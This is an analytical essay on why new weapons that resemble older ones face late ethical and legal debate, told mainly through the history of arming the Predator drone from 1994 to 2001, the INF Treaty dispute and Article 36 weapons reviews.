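# Why weapons that resemble older ones are debated late: armed drones, cyber weapons and frontier AI

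## How a weapon comes to count as new

The ethical and legal debate about a new weapon often starts only after armed forces have begun to use it. One common explanation is that new weapons tend to resemble old ones. A missile fired from a drone resembles one fired from a crewed aircraft, and an official can liken a cyber weapon (software that damages computers or the machines they control) to a bomb or a wiretap, depending on which comparison suits the official's purpose. This matters because much of weapons law applies to particular kinds of weapon. According to NYU Law's research guide *Researching the International Weapons Law*, treaties on conventional arms usually govern only specific categories, and it is uncertain how existing rules cover newer weapons such as cyber weapons. How a weapon is classified therefore does much to determine who will examine it.

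The armed drone is the best-known case of a late debate. It is an aircraft that carries weapons but no crew; people fly it remotely and decide when it fires. The United States first used one in combat in 2001. In June 2009 Bergen and Tiedemann (2009), in *The Drone War*, wrote that the campaign against Al Qaeda and the Taliban in Pakistan, "essentially a program of assassination", had gone ahead with little public discussion or congressional investigation of whether it was legal or effective. That October the journalist Jane Mayer made the same complaint in The New Yorker, in a passage that the blog post *Privatized Flying Armies of Robotic Killer Assassins Found Problematic* (2009) reproduced. By then strikes were roughly four times as frequent as in President Bush's last three years. Summarising Mayer's article, Trachok (2009) reported that President Obama had authorised forty-one strikes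 since taking office, as many as Bush had in those three years.

Armed drones have been in use since 2001, but organised argument about them took most of a decade to develop. Four terms help to state a possible reason for the delay. *Incremental framing* presents a technology as an extension of something already accepted, so that existing rules seem to suffice. *Categorical framing* presents it as a separate class that needs its own rules or a ban. The *precedent* is the older weapon or technology that people compare the new one to when deciding which rules apply. *Deployment* is first operational use, as distinct from testing or purchase.

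Either framing can be honest, since almost any weapon continues an earlier one in some respects and departs from it in others. Mayer was describing a use of lethal force, not the airframe, when she wrote "radically new and geographically unbounded". Someone comparing hardware and someone comparing practices can disagree about whether the same drone is new, and both be right.

### Where somebody could ask

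Before deployment there are at least five points at which a person with some standing could ask whether a weapon is acceptable:

- At funding approval, legislators and budget officials act when a ministry asks for money, and a large or unfamiliar item usually draws more questions than an upgrade to something they already pay for.
- In arms-control compliance, government treaty specialists act when a planned system might meet the definition of something a treaty limits.
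- In a weapons review, a state's legal check on whether a new weapon would break international law, military lawyers act once somebody has decided that the thing in front of them is a new weapon.
- In diplomacy, foreign ministries act when a state or group of states gets the weapon onto the agenda of an international meeting.
- In public advocacy, campaigners and journalists act when they have victims to point to or a danger they can explain, and smaller groups often wait for one of the large "gatekeeper" organisations to move first.

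At the first three points, whether anyone is prompted to question a weapon depends heavily on how officials have already classified it. This makes incremental framing effective, because the people who use it can avoid an argument about ethics altogether. A budget line for "improved" aircraft or a missile already in the inventory gives nobody a particular reason to raise ethical questions.

Diplomacy and advocacy lack even that trigger, so someone has to choose to begin. The British advocacy group Article 36 (2017) wants multilateral bodies to examine military uses of new science early, partly because doing so shapes the "starting presumptions" of any later response. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, which draws lessons from past disarmament negotiations, recommends pursuing restrictions on behaviour and operational use. That approach would suit a weapon that is new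 mainly in how people use it.

All five points also depend on a government knowing what technology is being developed. According to a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, ICRC (2018), private firms and other non-state actors increasingly develop technology with military uses, and governments may not know about this work.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if someone does ask early, there is a well-known reason to expect a poor answer. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young and people could still steer it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify steering it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become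 costly and slow".

The first half holds because young technologies are still changing shape. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that their effects become evident only as people build them into products, deploy them and come to depend on them. The second half holds for weapons partly because of price. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) observes that people's use of a technology becomes much harder to influence once the technology is cheap and widely available. Weapons also have what the ICRC post calls systems effects, which are consequences that may not show until a weapon is in widespread use. For example, testing whether a drone hits its target can't show what happens when a government finds that it can keep up strikes for years in a country where it has no troops at risk.

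A familiar precedent makes both halves worse. Take the early stage, when information is scarce. The precedent fills the gap: the effects of the old weapon are known, the new one is like the old one, so its effects are known too, and there is no need to go looking. The comparison behind this reasoning may be perfectly true. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, gives an example from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In discussions of whether engineered nanoparticles were hazardous, people often remarked that everyone already breathes nanoparticles in diesel exhaust, soot and sea air. So everyone does. But accidental particles come in many sizes and shapes while engineered ones are uniform, and Sparrow thought the engineered kind were therefore likely to behave very differently. (He added that some of the familiar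 ones kill thousands of people a year, which rather spoils the reassurance.)

Checking a system part by part is a second way to miss something early. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe describes how the US road-safety regulator handled a fatal crash in May 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing the highway. The regulator broke Autopilot down into lane centring, emergency braking and cruise control. It found that the braking was designed for rear-end collisions and that the system could not be expected to handle a vehicle crossing the car's path. This was useful, but in Stilgoe's view, treating Autopilot as a set of merely incremental innovations left the larger questions unexamined. A separate investigation found that the driver had spent 37 and a half minutes on Autopilot and had his hands off the wheel for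 37 of them, which a list of components would not show. It is easy to treat an armed drone the same way, since aircraft, missiles and remote control all had long histories by 2001.

When the debate starts late, acceptance of the older weapon makes the new one harder to restrict. Critics have to explain why the old weapon is still acceptable or argue for restricting both. By then the new weapon also has a record of use that its defenders can cite.

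The dilemma is easy to overstate, though. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions behind it, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about power looks weakest for weapons, because in the early years of a military programme, when the technology is supposed to be easy to steer, the people steering it are mostly those who want the weapon. They could easily restrict it but have little wish to, and better forecasts wouldn't change that.

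Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as a reason to give up. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite it but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment. They also draw from him the point that knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody has experience operating the technology in question. Precedents provide this kind of knowledge, but they cause trouble when people treat a weapon's resemblance to older ones as a reason to stop asking questions. An official in 2001 who asked what governments had done with earlier means of killing at a distance would also have been reasoning from precedent, and might have ended up with more questions than they started with.

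### The novelty trap

Collingridge's account is mostly about ignorance. In 2004, the anthropologist Steve Rayner added an account of incentives, which he called the "novelty trap". In Stilgoe's restatement, companies have to advertise a technology as ground-breaking to attract investors, while persuading regulators that it is only an incremental step beyond what exists, so that they will leave it alone. Stilgoe's example is again Autopilot. A technology reporter called it "a giant leap toward full autonomy", and Tesla's chief executive encouraged such enthusiasm, but the company talked of "baby steps" when regulators asked about it.

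Sparrow documented the same two stories in nanotechnology, that it was revolutionary and that it was familiar. The report announcing the US government's research initiative promised "the Next Industrial Revolution". When the public seemed more likely to be frightened than impressed, promoters pointed out that car tyres had contained nanoscale carbon for decades, and one textbook cited a Roman glass cup from the fourth century. Sparrow noted that critics tended to do the reverse, stressing revolution when they wanted people to worry.

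This proves less than it first appears to. Sparrow says that most contributors to the debate used only one story from each pair, and that the two can be made compatible with some care. A field can contain both claims without any one person telling different audiences different things. To show that a weapon's promoters were in the trap, one would want evidence that the same office, or at least the same programme, told funders one thing and reviewers another. The term is also now used more loosely. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) applies it to AI researchers who exaggerate the speed and inventiveness of their work and play down worries about safety and reliability. That is a real problem, but researchers can do this without calling their work ordinary.

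According to Stilgoe, Rayner also argued that presuming a technology is new gets in the way of learning, because innovators can then claim that the failures of earlier technologies won't recur. Calling a technology new may therefore postpone scrutiny, just as calling it old can. Even when people accept that a technology is in a class of its own, they don't necessarily debate it early.

### The case for old rules

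Many lawyers would object that old rules usually do fit new tools. Dickinson (2026) makes this case in *Law Proofing the Future*, tracing alarm over new technology from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT. "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm," he writes, and general law on injury, contract and crime can deal with both. He argues that rules written for a particular technology entrench the firms that helped to shape them and go out of date faster than agencies can revise them. He allows that law should sometimes change in response to technology, but rarely and modestly.

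Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, discusses an older form of the argument. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued that a "law of cyberspace" would be about as illuminating as a "law of the horse", a collection of cases with nothing in common except the animal. Lawyers who think this way respond to something new by asking how existing doctrine applies to it, a habit Brownsword calls "coherentist". The law scholar Ebrahim Afsah takes a similar position on national security in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, concluding that existing normative frameworks can absorb most of the risks that AI creates in that area. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, does have general principles that apply to weapons nobody had imagined when states agreed on those principles.

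Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, offers a way to tell when a new technology needs a legal response. She agrees that many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need none. Where a technology makes new conduct possible, she identifies four kinds of problem: people may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage that conduct; it may be unclear how an existing rule applies; a rule may apply clearly but cover too much or too little; or a rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true. Framing a weapon as incremental amounts to claiming that none of these problems arises, which is sometimes correct but has to be checked.

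Brownsword's history suggests the need to check whether old rules still fit. In the nineteenth century, courts responded to factories and railways by adopting stricter forms of liability, rather than simply continuing to require fault. Late debate is not peculiar to weapons. The first birth from in vitro fertilisation was in 1978, and Britain did not pass a statute on it until 1990.

Dickinson's argument also carries less weight for weapons because it relies on courts to adapt general rules by deciding one dispute after another. People harmed by a covert strike in a foreign country seldom get a court hearing, so a general rule can fit a weapon well on paper and still go for years without anyone publicly applying it to the facts. Treating a weapon as an incremental change could therefore be legally correct and still explain the lack of public debate.

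### Testing the explanation

This explanation is plausible, but the drone case alone can't confirm it. One test is to compare weapons that people debated before deployment with weapons they debated afterwards. If precedent matters, the weapons debated late should mostly have had a close and accepted precedent. Those debated early should have lacked one, or critics should have successfully challenged the comparison. Dates alone would be weak evidence, since many things can delay a debate. Finding officials at one of the five points who cited the older weapon as their reason for not looking further would be much stronger evidence.

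Causes other than a weapon's resemblance to older ones could produce the same delay. Secrecy is the most obvious. Mayer blamed the CIA's secrecy for the lack of any visible system of accountability, and people can't easily debate what they don't know about. If secrecy explains the delay, debate should follow disclosure fairly promptly whatever the weapon resembles, and a weapon adopted openly should be debated on time even if it looks familiar. Urgency could also explain the delay. The United States first used the armed drone in the weeks after the attacks of September 11, when few officials wanted to take up questions that would take time to answer. If urgency was the cause, similar weapons adopted in calmer years should have been debated sooner.

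A weapon may also be debated late simply because few people are interested, and part of the drone record seems to fit this explanation better than the one based on precedent. According to McKelvey's *Media Coverage of the Drone Program* (2013), news coverage of the drone programme fell short in 2009 and 2010, and changed once potential targets included American citizens and the strikes spread to countries such as Yemen, Libya and Somalia. The aircraft still looked as much like other aircraft as before. However, the new targets and locations could also have been what made the comparison with ordinary air power unconvincing. Both explanations fit the timing, and only what journalists and officials said at the time could show which is right.

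Other technologies vary the conditions, though less neatly than an experiment would. States have kept cyber weapons at least as secret as drones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of secrecy from that of precedent. Campaigners tried to start a public debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, before they were deployed. The developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, call their own product new. These cases are few, and the causes tend to occur together. The sample is also skewed because it includes only weapons that people eventually argued about. Some of the weapons that never provoked an argument may have raised no issue that needed one.

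## How the Predator drone was armed, 1994 to 2001

For about eighty years before the Predator, American forces had tried to arm pilotless aircraft, with little success. The Kettering Bug, an "aerial torpedo" from the First World War, never saw action, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces packed worn-out bombers with explosives and flew them by automatic pilot. According to the preface to Ehrhard's *Air Force UAVs* (2010), their commander, General Arnold, hoped such machines would save airmen's lives.

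Those early machines were flying bombs that destroyed themselves on arrival, but later drones carried weapons and came back. The Navy had a drone helicopter that could carry torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs, though it never used them in combat. In 1964 testers dropped bombs from the Firebee, a jet drone otherwise used as a target. On 14 December 1971 an Air Force squadron in California fired a television-guided Maverick missile from one, the first launch of an air-to-ground missile from a remotely piloted aircraft.

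Ehrhard shows that the Air Force stayed interested in strike drones for several years after the Vietnam War, although Air & Space Magazine says its interest ended with the war. It spent almost $50 million on them in the mid-1970s and planned to buy 145 BGM-34C drones, which could carry cameras, jammers or bombs. The BGM-34C failed mainly because it was expensive and awkward to operate. A crewed plane had to launch it, a helicopter had to catch it in mid-air as it parachuted down, and crews needed a day to get a reconnaissance drone ready to fly again, compared with three hours for an A-10 attack aircraft.

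Arms control also worked against the BGM-34C. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, limited long-range cruise missiles and defined them broadly enough to include an air-launched drone that had been tested with weapons. The BGM-34C would therefore have used up part of the American allowance of nuclear cruise missiles, although it had no nuclear role. Ehrhard writes that this removed any remaining doubt that the programme would end. The treaty was probably a supporting cause, since a joint Air Force and Army study had recommended cancellation in December 1977. But it did establish that a drone could count as a cruise missile in an arms treaty even if it came home after each flight, a precedent that officials could have remembered in 2000.

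### A reconnaissance aircraft with wing mounts

The Predator was originally designed to carry cameras. In early 1993 President Clinton complained that nobody could find the Serb artillery shelling Sarajevo, and that July a Pentagon under secretary, John Deutch, ordered a drone that could fly 500 miles from its base and watch an area for at least 24 hours. His memo, which the journalist Richard Whittle obtained, appears in the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014). The aircraft first flew on 3 July 1994. Whittle (2011), in *Predator's Big Safari*, describes it as closer to a glider than a warplane, lighter than an economy car, with a small propeller at the back and a cruising speed of 80 knots.

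Its maker, the California company General Atomics, had weapons in mind from the beginning. Thomas Cassidy, who ran its aircraft business, thought that earlier drones had failed because they were too much like model aeroplanes. He wanted this one to do what aeroplanes do, and one of the things aeroplanes do is carry weapons. So the wings had hardpoints, which are reinforced places where crews can hang a payload, in this case up to 100 pounds on each side. (The company had shown an earlier drone at an air show in 1988, a "poor man's cruise missile" meant to crash into its target. It was also called Predator.)

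The first open proposal to arm the aircraft came from Congress. In 1996 Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, put $10 million into the House defence bill for a trial of guided weapons on the Predator or one of two other drones. He called this "the next logical step" for the technology. The Pentagon opposed the trial, and House and Senate negotiators took the money out of the bill. Presenting armed drones as a small step evidently wasn't enough by itself to get the trial funded, at least when the department that would have had to build the weapon didn't want it.

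The Air Force took control of the Predator in 1998, which brought in Big Safari, a procurement office that had been modifying aircraft for special and often classified purposes since the 1950s. An ordinary weapons programme goes through a study of requirements, a comparison of technologies, preliminary design, full development and two kinds of testing, with formal reviews in between. Big Safari could skip most of that. Its staff aimed for "the 80 percent solution" and called the rest "administrivia". The reviews mainly concern cost and performance rather than ethics, but skipping them gave outsiders fewer occasions to ask what the aircraft was for.

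The war in Kosovo in 1999 gave the Air Force a reason to change the Predator. NATO kept most of its planes above 15,000 feet to protect them from Serb missiles. Predators could fly below the clouds and find vehicles, but the pilots overhead couldn't see the video, so controllers in Italy had to describe a tank and the buildings around it over the radio. On 14 April the Air Force told Big Safari to fit the Predator with a laser designator within three weeks. A designator marks a target with a beam so that other aircraft can find and bomb the target. The engineers found one the Navy was already buying for its helicopters. They had it working on a test range on 4 May, but the Predator's front wheel collapsed on landing and wrecked it.

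A replacement reached the Balkans later that month. On 2 June a Predator crew marked a building where a Serb military vehicle was hidden, and an A-10 dropped a 500-pound bomb on it. The Predator had now taken part in an attack, although another aircraft still carried the bomb. The war ended almost immediately afterwards, and Air Combat Command, which ran the Predators, removed the designators and put them in storage because they weren't an official requirement.

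### "The next logical step"

General John Jumper had commanded US air forces in Europe during the Kosovo war and had suggested the designator. He took over Air Combat Command in February 2000 and was furious to learn that his staff had put it in a cupboard. On 1 May his headquarters sent a message to Air Force leaders announcing that the Predator was no longer just a reconnaissance aircraft and that the command was moving on to "the next logical step" of arming it.

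Weldon had used the same words four years earlier, but he was proposing to go from a camera to a missile. By 2000 the Predator had already helped a crewed aircraft hit a target, so Jumper could present the missile as a way to save time between finding a target and striking it. He gave essentially this reason in the *Testimony of General (Ret) John P. Jumper* (2022), written for the Senate Judiciary Committee, where he said it was evident after Kosovo that the aircraft should carry weapons for urgent targets. There is no sign that he used the phrase to hide anything. Air & Space Magazine calls the same step "a giant one", for technical, legal and cultural reasons.

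Arming the Predator was cheap. On 21 June an Air Force colonel, Robert Dehnert, gave Jumper three choices of weapon. One was a small guided bomb that was six or seven years from production, and another was a miniature cruise missile that was even further off. The third was the Army's Hellfire, a laser-guided missile that helicopters carried for destroying tanks. It weighed about 100 pounds and had been used in combat since 1991, and the Army had thousands in stock. Dehnert estimated that fitting it to the Predator would cost $485,000. In July he proposed a fast plan for $1.5 million and a slower one for $1.3 million. Jumper found $3 million and told Big Safari to do both.

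Most of the questions that followed were about engineering. Nobody knew whether the Predator could fire a Hellfire "without knocking it out of the sky", as Big Safari's director put it to the Army's experts. The missile's exhaust reached 1,050 degrees Fahrenheit. A spring held the missile on its rail until the motor pushed with 600 pounds of force, which might have torn the wing off, so the force needed for release had to be cut to about 235 pounds. The missile's software was designed for launch from a helicopter below 2,000 feet, but a Predator usually flew at about 15,000.

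The Air Force also needed Congress to approve funding for the project, small as it was. A service must get approval for a "new start" when it wants to begin something that its earlier budget requests didn't mention, and members of Congress had severely criticised the Air Force in 1999 for neglecting to do this. On 30 August 2000 an Air Force legal office forbade any physical work on the aircraft until the approval arrived, which halted the project for ten days. Congressional leaders gave their approval on about 21 September. The budget rules thus treated the armed Predator as new only as an item of spending, and required the Air Force to explain where the money came from.

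### The treaty dispute

The serious obstacle was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed on 8 December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,300 miles. The treaty defined a cruise missile as any unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relied on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. It prohibited any ground-launched cruise missile within that range that was "a weapon-delivery vehicle".

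An armed Predator fits this description fairly well. It is uncrewed, takes off from the ground, and has an engine, wings, enough range and a weapon to deliver. According to Air & Space Magazine, Congress had already limited a joint drone office set up in the late 1980s to "nonlethal" drones because of the treaty. In June 2000, Dehnert had warned Jumper that a Pentagon committee, the Compliance Review Group, would have to rule on whether the treaty allowed an armed Predator, and that an unfavourable ruling would stop the project. Then the State Department's general counsel concluded that an armed Predator would be a ground-launched cruise missile, and therefore illegal.

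E-mails published by the National Security Archive show how the Air Force reacted. On 8 September a staff colonel passed on a warning that the opinion would be a "serious setback" both for the Predator and for a planned family of unmanned combat aircraft. "Sir we need help!" he told the assistant vice chief of staff, and advised bringing in the Air Force's two most senior leaders. Later that month Jumper wrote to the chief of staff, General Michael Ryan, that they should not allow the opinion "to stand or to ripen". Ryan agreed, and thanked him for volunteering to be the "Junk Yard Dog" on the matter. In these summaries, at least, the officers worry about losing a programme and want the opinion overturned, and none of them asks whether the State Department's lawyer might be right.

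Meanwhile, the engineers did what work the lawyers allowed. They could not attach a missile to a complete Predator, because that might create the banned object. So they took the wings off, rested them on sawhorses, mounted the launcher and a test missile on one wing, and ran wires to the flight computer in the fuselage. They could then check that the parts worked together without legally having an armed drone. Whittle reports that by 17 October they had done all the work they could this way, and the project then sat idle for nine and a half weeks.

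Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, who by then wanted the Predator armed, made the argument that allowed the project to go ahead. He had been a State Department official when American diplomats negotiated the INF Treaty. He pointed out that a cruise missile by definition has a warhead, and the Predator had none. It was a platform with landing gear, designed to return to base after a mission. The warhead was in the Hellfire missile it carried, which flies only a few miles.

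On 21 December 2000 Jacques Gansler, the under secretary of defence in charge of buying weapons, certified that the Predator tests complied with the INF Treaty and other arms agreements. He cleared an experimental combat drone, the X-45A, in the same memo. The written justifications are still classified, so it is impossible to say how much weight the reviewers gave Clarke's argument. Scott (2001) wrote in *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that a board of Defense and State officials relied on the phrase "weapon-delivery vehicle", which they thought specific enough to exclude armed drones. According to Scott, they also warned that such aircraft might still count as cruise missiles in future, which suggests they did not find the question easy.

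Clarke's argument has common sense on its side. People ordinarily use the word "missile" for something that doesn't come back, and if every reusable aircraft that releases a weapon were a missile, only the pilot would distinguish a bomber from one. But the INF Treaty's definition specifies an unmanned vehicle and mentions neither warheads nor return flights. The BGM-34C also counts against his argument. That drone carried separate bombs and came home under a parachute, yet SALT II still counted it as a cruise missile. SALT II was a different agreement, which the Senate never ratified, so it couldn't settle what the INF Treaty meant. But it shows that American officials had once accepted a similarly worded definition that covered a reusable drone.

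Russia never accepted the American reading. The State Department publicly defended that reading in a 2017 fact sheet, reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017). The department argued that "missile" in the treaty meant a one-way system and that armed drones were "two-way, reusable", but acknowledged that Russia had first objected more than fifteen years earlier. Scott had written in December 2001 that Russia raised no serious objection; both statements can be true if Russia first objected during 2002. The Arms Control Association quotes a later Russian reply to American accusations, which again placed strike drones under the definition of land-based cruise missiles.

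According to TASS, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the United States had refused a protocol that would have separated armed drones from cruise missiles in the treaty's text. He also said that no such drones existed when the treaty was signed, which overlooks the Firebee. Russian firms were themselves developing armed drones, as stated in the fact sheet, so Moscow's complaint was not disinterested. No court or joint commission resolved it. According to the US Department of Defense, the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

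The Predator resembled both a cruise missile, which was forbidden, and an attack aircraft, which was accepted. It had no crew, like a missile, but it was built to return from its flights, like an aircraft. Officials couldn't tell from the hardware alone which resemblance mattered, so they had to choose which feature to classify it by. Those who wanted the weapon argued that it should be classified by its ability to return, and officials accepted that argument.

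In 2000 the Predator came under scrutiny because it resembled a missile, which complicates the idea that resemblance to older weapons delays scrutiny. If it had not resembled any weapon covered by the treaty, the Compliance Review Group would have had no reason to hold it up. But the treaty required reviewers to decide only whether the Predator counted as a missile. Once they decided it didn't, they treated it by default as an aircraft carrying a familiar weapon and ended the review.

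### From tanks to a man in a house

Once the treaty was no longer an obstacle, the work went quickly. On 23 January 2001 the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a small mountain in California and fired a Hellfire without explosives at a tank three miles away. On 16 February they fired another from a Predator in flight over a Nevada range, and five days later they fired a live one from 2,000 feet. General Atomics issued a press release about the first flight test.

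By then the project had a second purpose. In September 2000 the Air Force had begun flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan for the CIA, to look for Osama bin Laden, whose organisation had bombed two American embassies in 1998. If a Predator found him, submarines were to fire cruise missiles. On two of these flights the camera showed a tall man in white robes at a compound near Kandahar, and analysts concluded that he was probably bin Laden. Nobody could strike in time. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had also wanted enough information on bin Laden's movements to be confident that he would still be in the same place when the missiles arrived.

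Jumper announced his decision to arm the Predator nearly two months before the CIA's director agreed even to the unarmed flights, and at first his project had nothing to do with the CIA. The two efforts came together later, when Air Force and CIA officers realised that if the drone carried its own missile, they would not have to wait for a submarine. The timing of Jumper's decision and his project's initial independence, both shown in the later documents, are evidence against Whittle's 2011 suggestion that the White House's interest in bin Laden lay behind the hurry to arm the Predator in mid-2000.

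This changed what the Hellfire had to do. Jumper had wanted to hit vehicles like those that got away in Kosovo. In the spring of 2001 the CIA paid Big Safari to build an adobe house on the California range, modelled on bin Laden's residence, and crews fired missiles into it to test their effect on plywood figures inside. Because a Hellfire concentrates its blast to get through armour, it went through the wall and buried itself in the ground. Anyone not very close to it would probably have survived. The team began asking the Army how to make the missile throw out fragments and kill over a wider area.

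At about the same time, a consultant was working out how to fly the aircraft from the United States, using a satellite link to Europe and a fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic. Within a year, the project's aim had changed from hitting tanks with a helicopter's missile mounted on a slow aeroplane to killing a chosen person in a house on the other side of the world. None of the steps in between was very large. Both the adobe house and the cable came after the treaty review, so Gansler can't have considered them when giving clearance.

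### The debate of summer 2001

Officials in Washington argued about whether to fly the Predator unarmed while the armed version was being prepared. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, gives the best account of the argument. Clarke, whom the new Bush administration had kept on, wanted unarmed flights to resume as soon as the weather allowed. Cofer Black, the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, preferred to wait for the armed version. He feared that the Taliban would shoot down an unarmed one and parade "a charred Predator in front of CNN", which might end the programme before it had done anything useful.

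Much of the quarrel was over money. A Predator cost about $3 million, and the Pentagon and the CIA each thought the other should pay if one crashed. In July the deputy national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, ordered them to have armed aircraft ready by 1 September. He also ordered them to agree by 1 August on how to share the cost, but they didn't.

George Tenet, the CIA's director, raised the questions that now seem most important. "This was new ground," he told the Commission. He had wanted to know what the chain of command was, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA doing this outside normal military command. When two senior colleagues said that either of them would happily pull the trigger, Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do so.

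On 1 August a committee of deputies from the main departments concluded that it would be legal for the CIA to kill bin Laden or one of his lieutenants with the Predator. They reasoned that such a strike was self-defence and so did not break the ban on assassination in Executive Order 12333. That left open who would authorise a strike, who would fire and who would pay. (Whittle has policymakers still divided over the legality in September, while the Commission treats it as settled and the command arrangements as unsettled.)

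The United States had taken a different position on other countries' strikes. In July 2001 its ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, publicly criticised Israel's targeted killings of Palestinian militants as extrajudicial. Bin Laden's case differed in some ways. For example, he had attacked American embassies and was living under a government that refused to give him up. But Israel also claimed self-defence, and its killings were the nearest existing example of a state using precise strikes against named people. Nobody mentions them in the Commission's account of the August and September meetings.

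Cabinet-level officials discussed the armed Predator on 4 September. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, doubted that bin Laden was as easy to target as others had suggested. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wanted to go after him as part of a larger air attack, like the American raid on Libya in 1986. Paul O'Neill, the Treasury secretary, was "skittish", in the Commission's word, and cautioned the others about the implications of trying to kill an individual. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, summed up by saying the government needed the armed Predator but it wasn't ready. She had mentioned the following spring as a possibility.

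Al Qaeda attacked New York and Washington a week later. Within three days a team was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators, and crews were soon flying them over Afghanistan from a control station on the grounds of the CIA's headquarters in Virginia. On 7 October, the first night of the war, one Predator followed the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, from his house in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. Tommy Franks, the general in charge of the war, ordered a shot. It destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men the Americans took to be bodyguards, but Omar survived.

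### What officials asked and what they left out

Before deploying the armed Predator, government officials asked whether Congress had approved the money, whether the aircraft broke an arms treaty, whether the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with it, who would give the order, and who would pay for crashes. The weapon received more scrutiny than people tend to assume, and work stopped for a time over two of the questions.

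Other questions are missing from both Whittle's history and the Commission's:

- whether governments would use force more often, or in more countries, once they could do it without risking a crew;
- who would investigate when a strike killed the wrong people, and whether anyone outside the government would hear of it;
- how far down the organisation permission to kill would extend, after bin Laden and his deputies;
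- what the United States would say when other states did the same.

Neither account mentions a weapons review of the Predator and Hellfire together.

This silence is weak evidence, because much of the paperwork is still secret and both histories were written for other purposes. The Commission was investigating why the government had failed to stop Al Qaeda, so it was more interested in delay than in haste. Whittle was writing for an institute founded by the Air Force Association, and he tells a story of bold officers getting past bureaucrats. Both might have left out an official who sent a worried memo about the precedent for other countries. But the Commission's report includes O'Neill's remark, and its investigators would probably have heard about any sustained objection of principle at that level.

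### Precedent, secrecy and September 11

Secrecy explains less of this than one might expect. According to Air & Space Magazine, Jumper's project was not secret, but only the defence trade press was paying attention. Anyone could have objected to an armed drone between May 2000 and September 2001, but apparently hardly anyone did. That fits the explanation from precedent, since a missile on an aircraft was an old idea, but it fits lack of interest equally well. The Air Force owned sixteen Predators in the spring of 2000, and few people outside the military had heard of them.

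The CIA's part was the new element, and it was secret. On 11 July 2001, the day of Hadley's order, the Air Force wrote to ten members of Congress that it was moving $2.275 million "to complete the Hellfire demonstration" and develop tactics for firing weapons from drones. According to the National Security Archive, the real purpose was to have armed Predators available for killing bin Laden. The members did not learn of that plan from the letter, so it could hardly have started a public argument about targeted killing, however unfamiliar the weapon looked.

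What officials did and didn't argue about is better evidence of precedent's influence. The previous section suggested looking for someone who cited an older weapon as a reason not to look further. Clarke came close when he used the Predator's likeness to an ordinary aircraft to end the treaty review, although he was answering the question at hand and not avoiding another one. Tenet's case is stronger evidence. He seems to have had no difficulty with a missile on a drone as such, but he began to have doubts where the accepted comparison failed, because an Air Force pilot who fires a missile has a chain of command behind him and a CIA officer had none. These questions arose when the user changed, more than a year after Jumper had settled the design.

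The attacks of September 11 sped up the armed Predator's deployment. When officials met on 4 September, they had not decided who would fire the missile, and Rice was thinking of deploying the aircraft in the spring. But urgency can't explain what happened in the sixteen months before the attacks, and the Commission found that the debates had done little to advance or delay the weapon, which officers and engineers were developing. Judging by that meeting, if there had been no attack and the government had taken until spring, it would have spent the time deciding whether the CIA or the Pentagon would fire the missile and which of them would pay for the aircraft.

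## What legal reviews of new weapons examine and what they miss

Most states have a treaty duty to review the legality of a new weapon before they use it. Such a review might have raised early questions about the armed drone, but neither Whittle's history nor the 9/11 Commission's report mentions one for the Predator armed with Hellfire missiles. The US Air Force has since published its rules for these reviews, and a lawyer could follow them fully without having to consider most of what people later argued about armed drones.

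### The duty in Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. According to the text that the ICRC reproduces, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances".

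The vast majority of states are parties to the protocol, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974. Nearly fifty years after states adopted Article 36, lawyers are still working on whether customary law imposes the duty on every state, who must carry out a review, what it must cover and when it must take place. Buchan (2026) examines these questions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*.

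Few states seem to have a standing procedure for reviewing new weapons. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, which dates from some time after 2006, mentions "only a few countries" with formal review mechanisms. An exact count is hard because Article 36 doesn't specify how states should do the review or require them to publish the result. According to the ICRC's commentary, quoted in the ICRC guide, the article "implies the obligation to establish internal procedures", but each government designs its own.

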